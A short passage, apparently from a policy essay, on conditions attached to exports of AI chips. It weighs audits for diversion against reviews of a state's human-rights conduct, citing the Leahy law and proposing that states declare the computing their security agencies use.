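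Political favouritism is a risk with both kinds of condition, but the risk is greater when officials judge a whole country. A future administration could excuse an ally's conduct.

The Leahy law, an American law on military aid, offers a compromise. It requires the United States to withhold aid from a foreign security unit if it has credible information that the unit committed gross violations of human rights, even if the unit didn't use American weapons. An exporter could similarly refuse to supply chips to any agency with such a record. But the state could still give that agency its older chips, so a condition meant to counter the use of other chips has to put the whole country's supply at risk.

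An exporter could use both kinds of condition, with officials continuing to audit the exported chips for diversion and reviewing the state's conduct whenever an approval came up for renewal, as G42's does in April 2027. They could make the review more concrete by asking the state to declare all the computing its security agencies use, including older and Chinese-made chips. The state could lie, but if a leak later exposed an undeclared system, officials could act on that clear breach without proving which chips had done the work.
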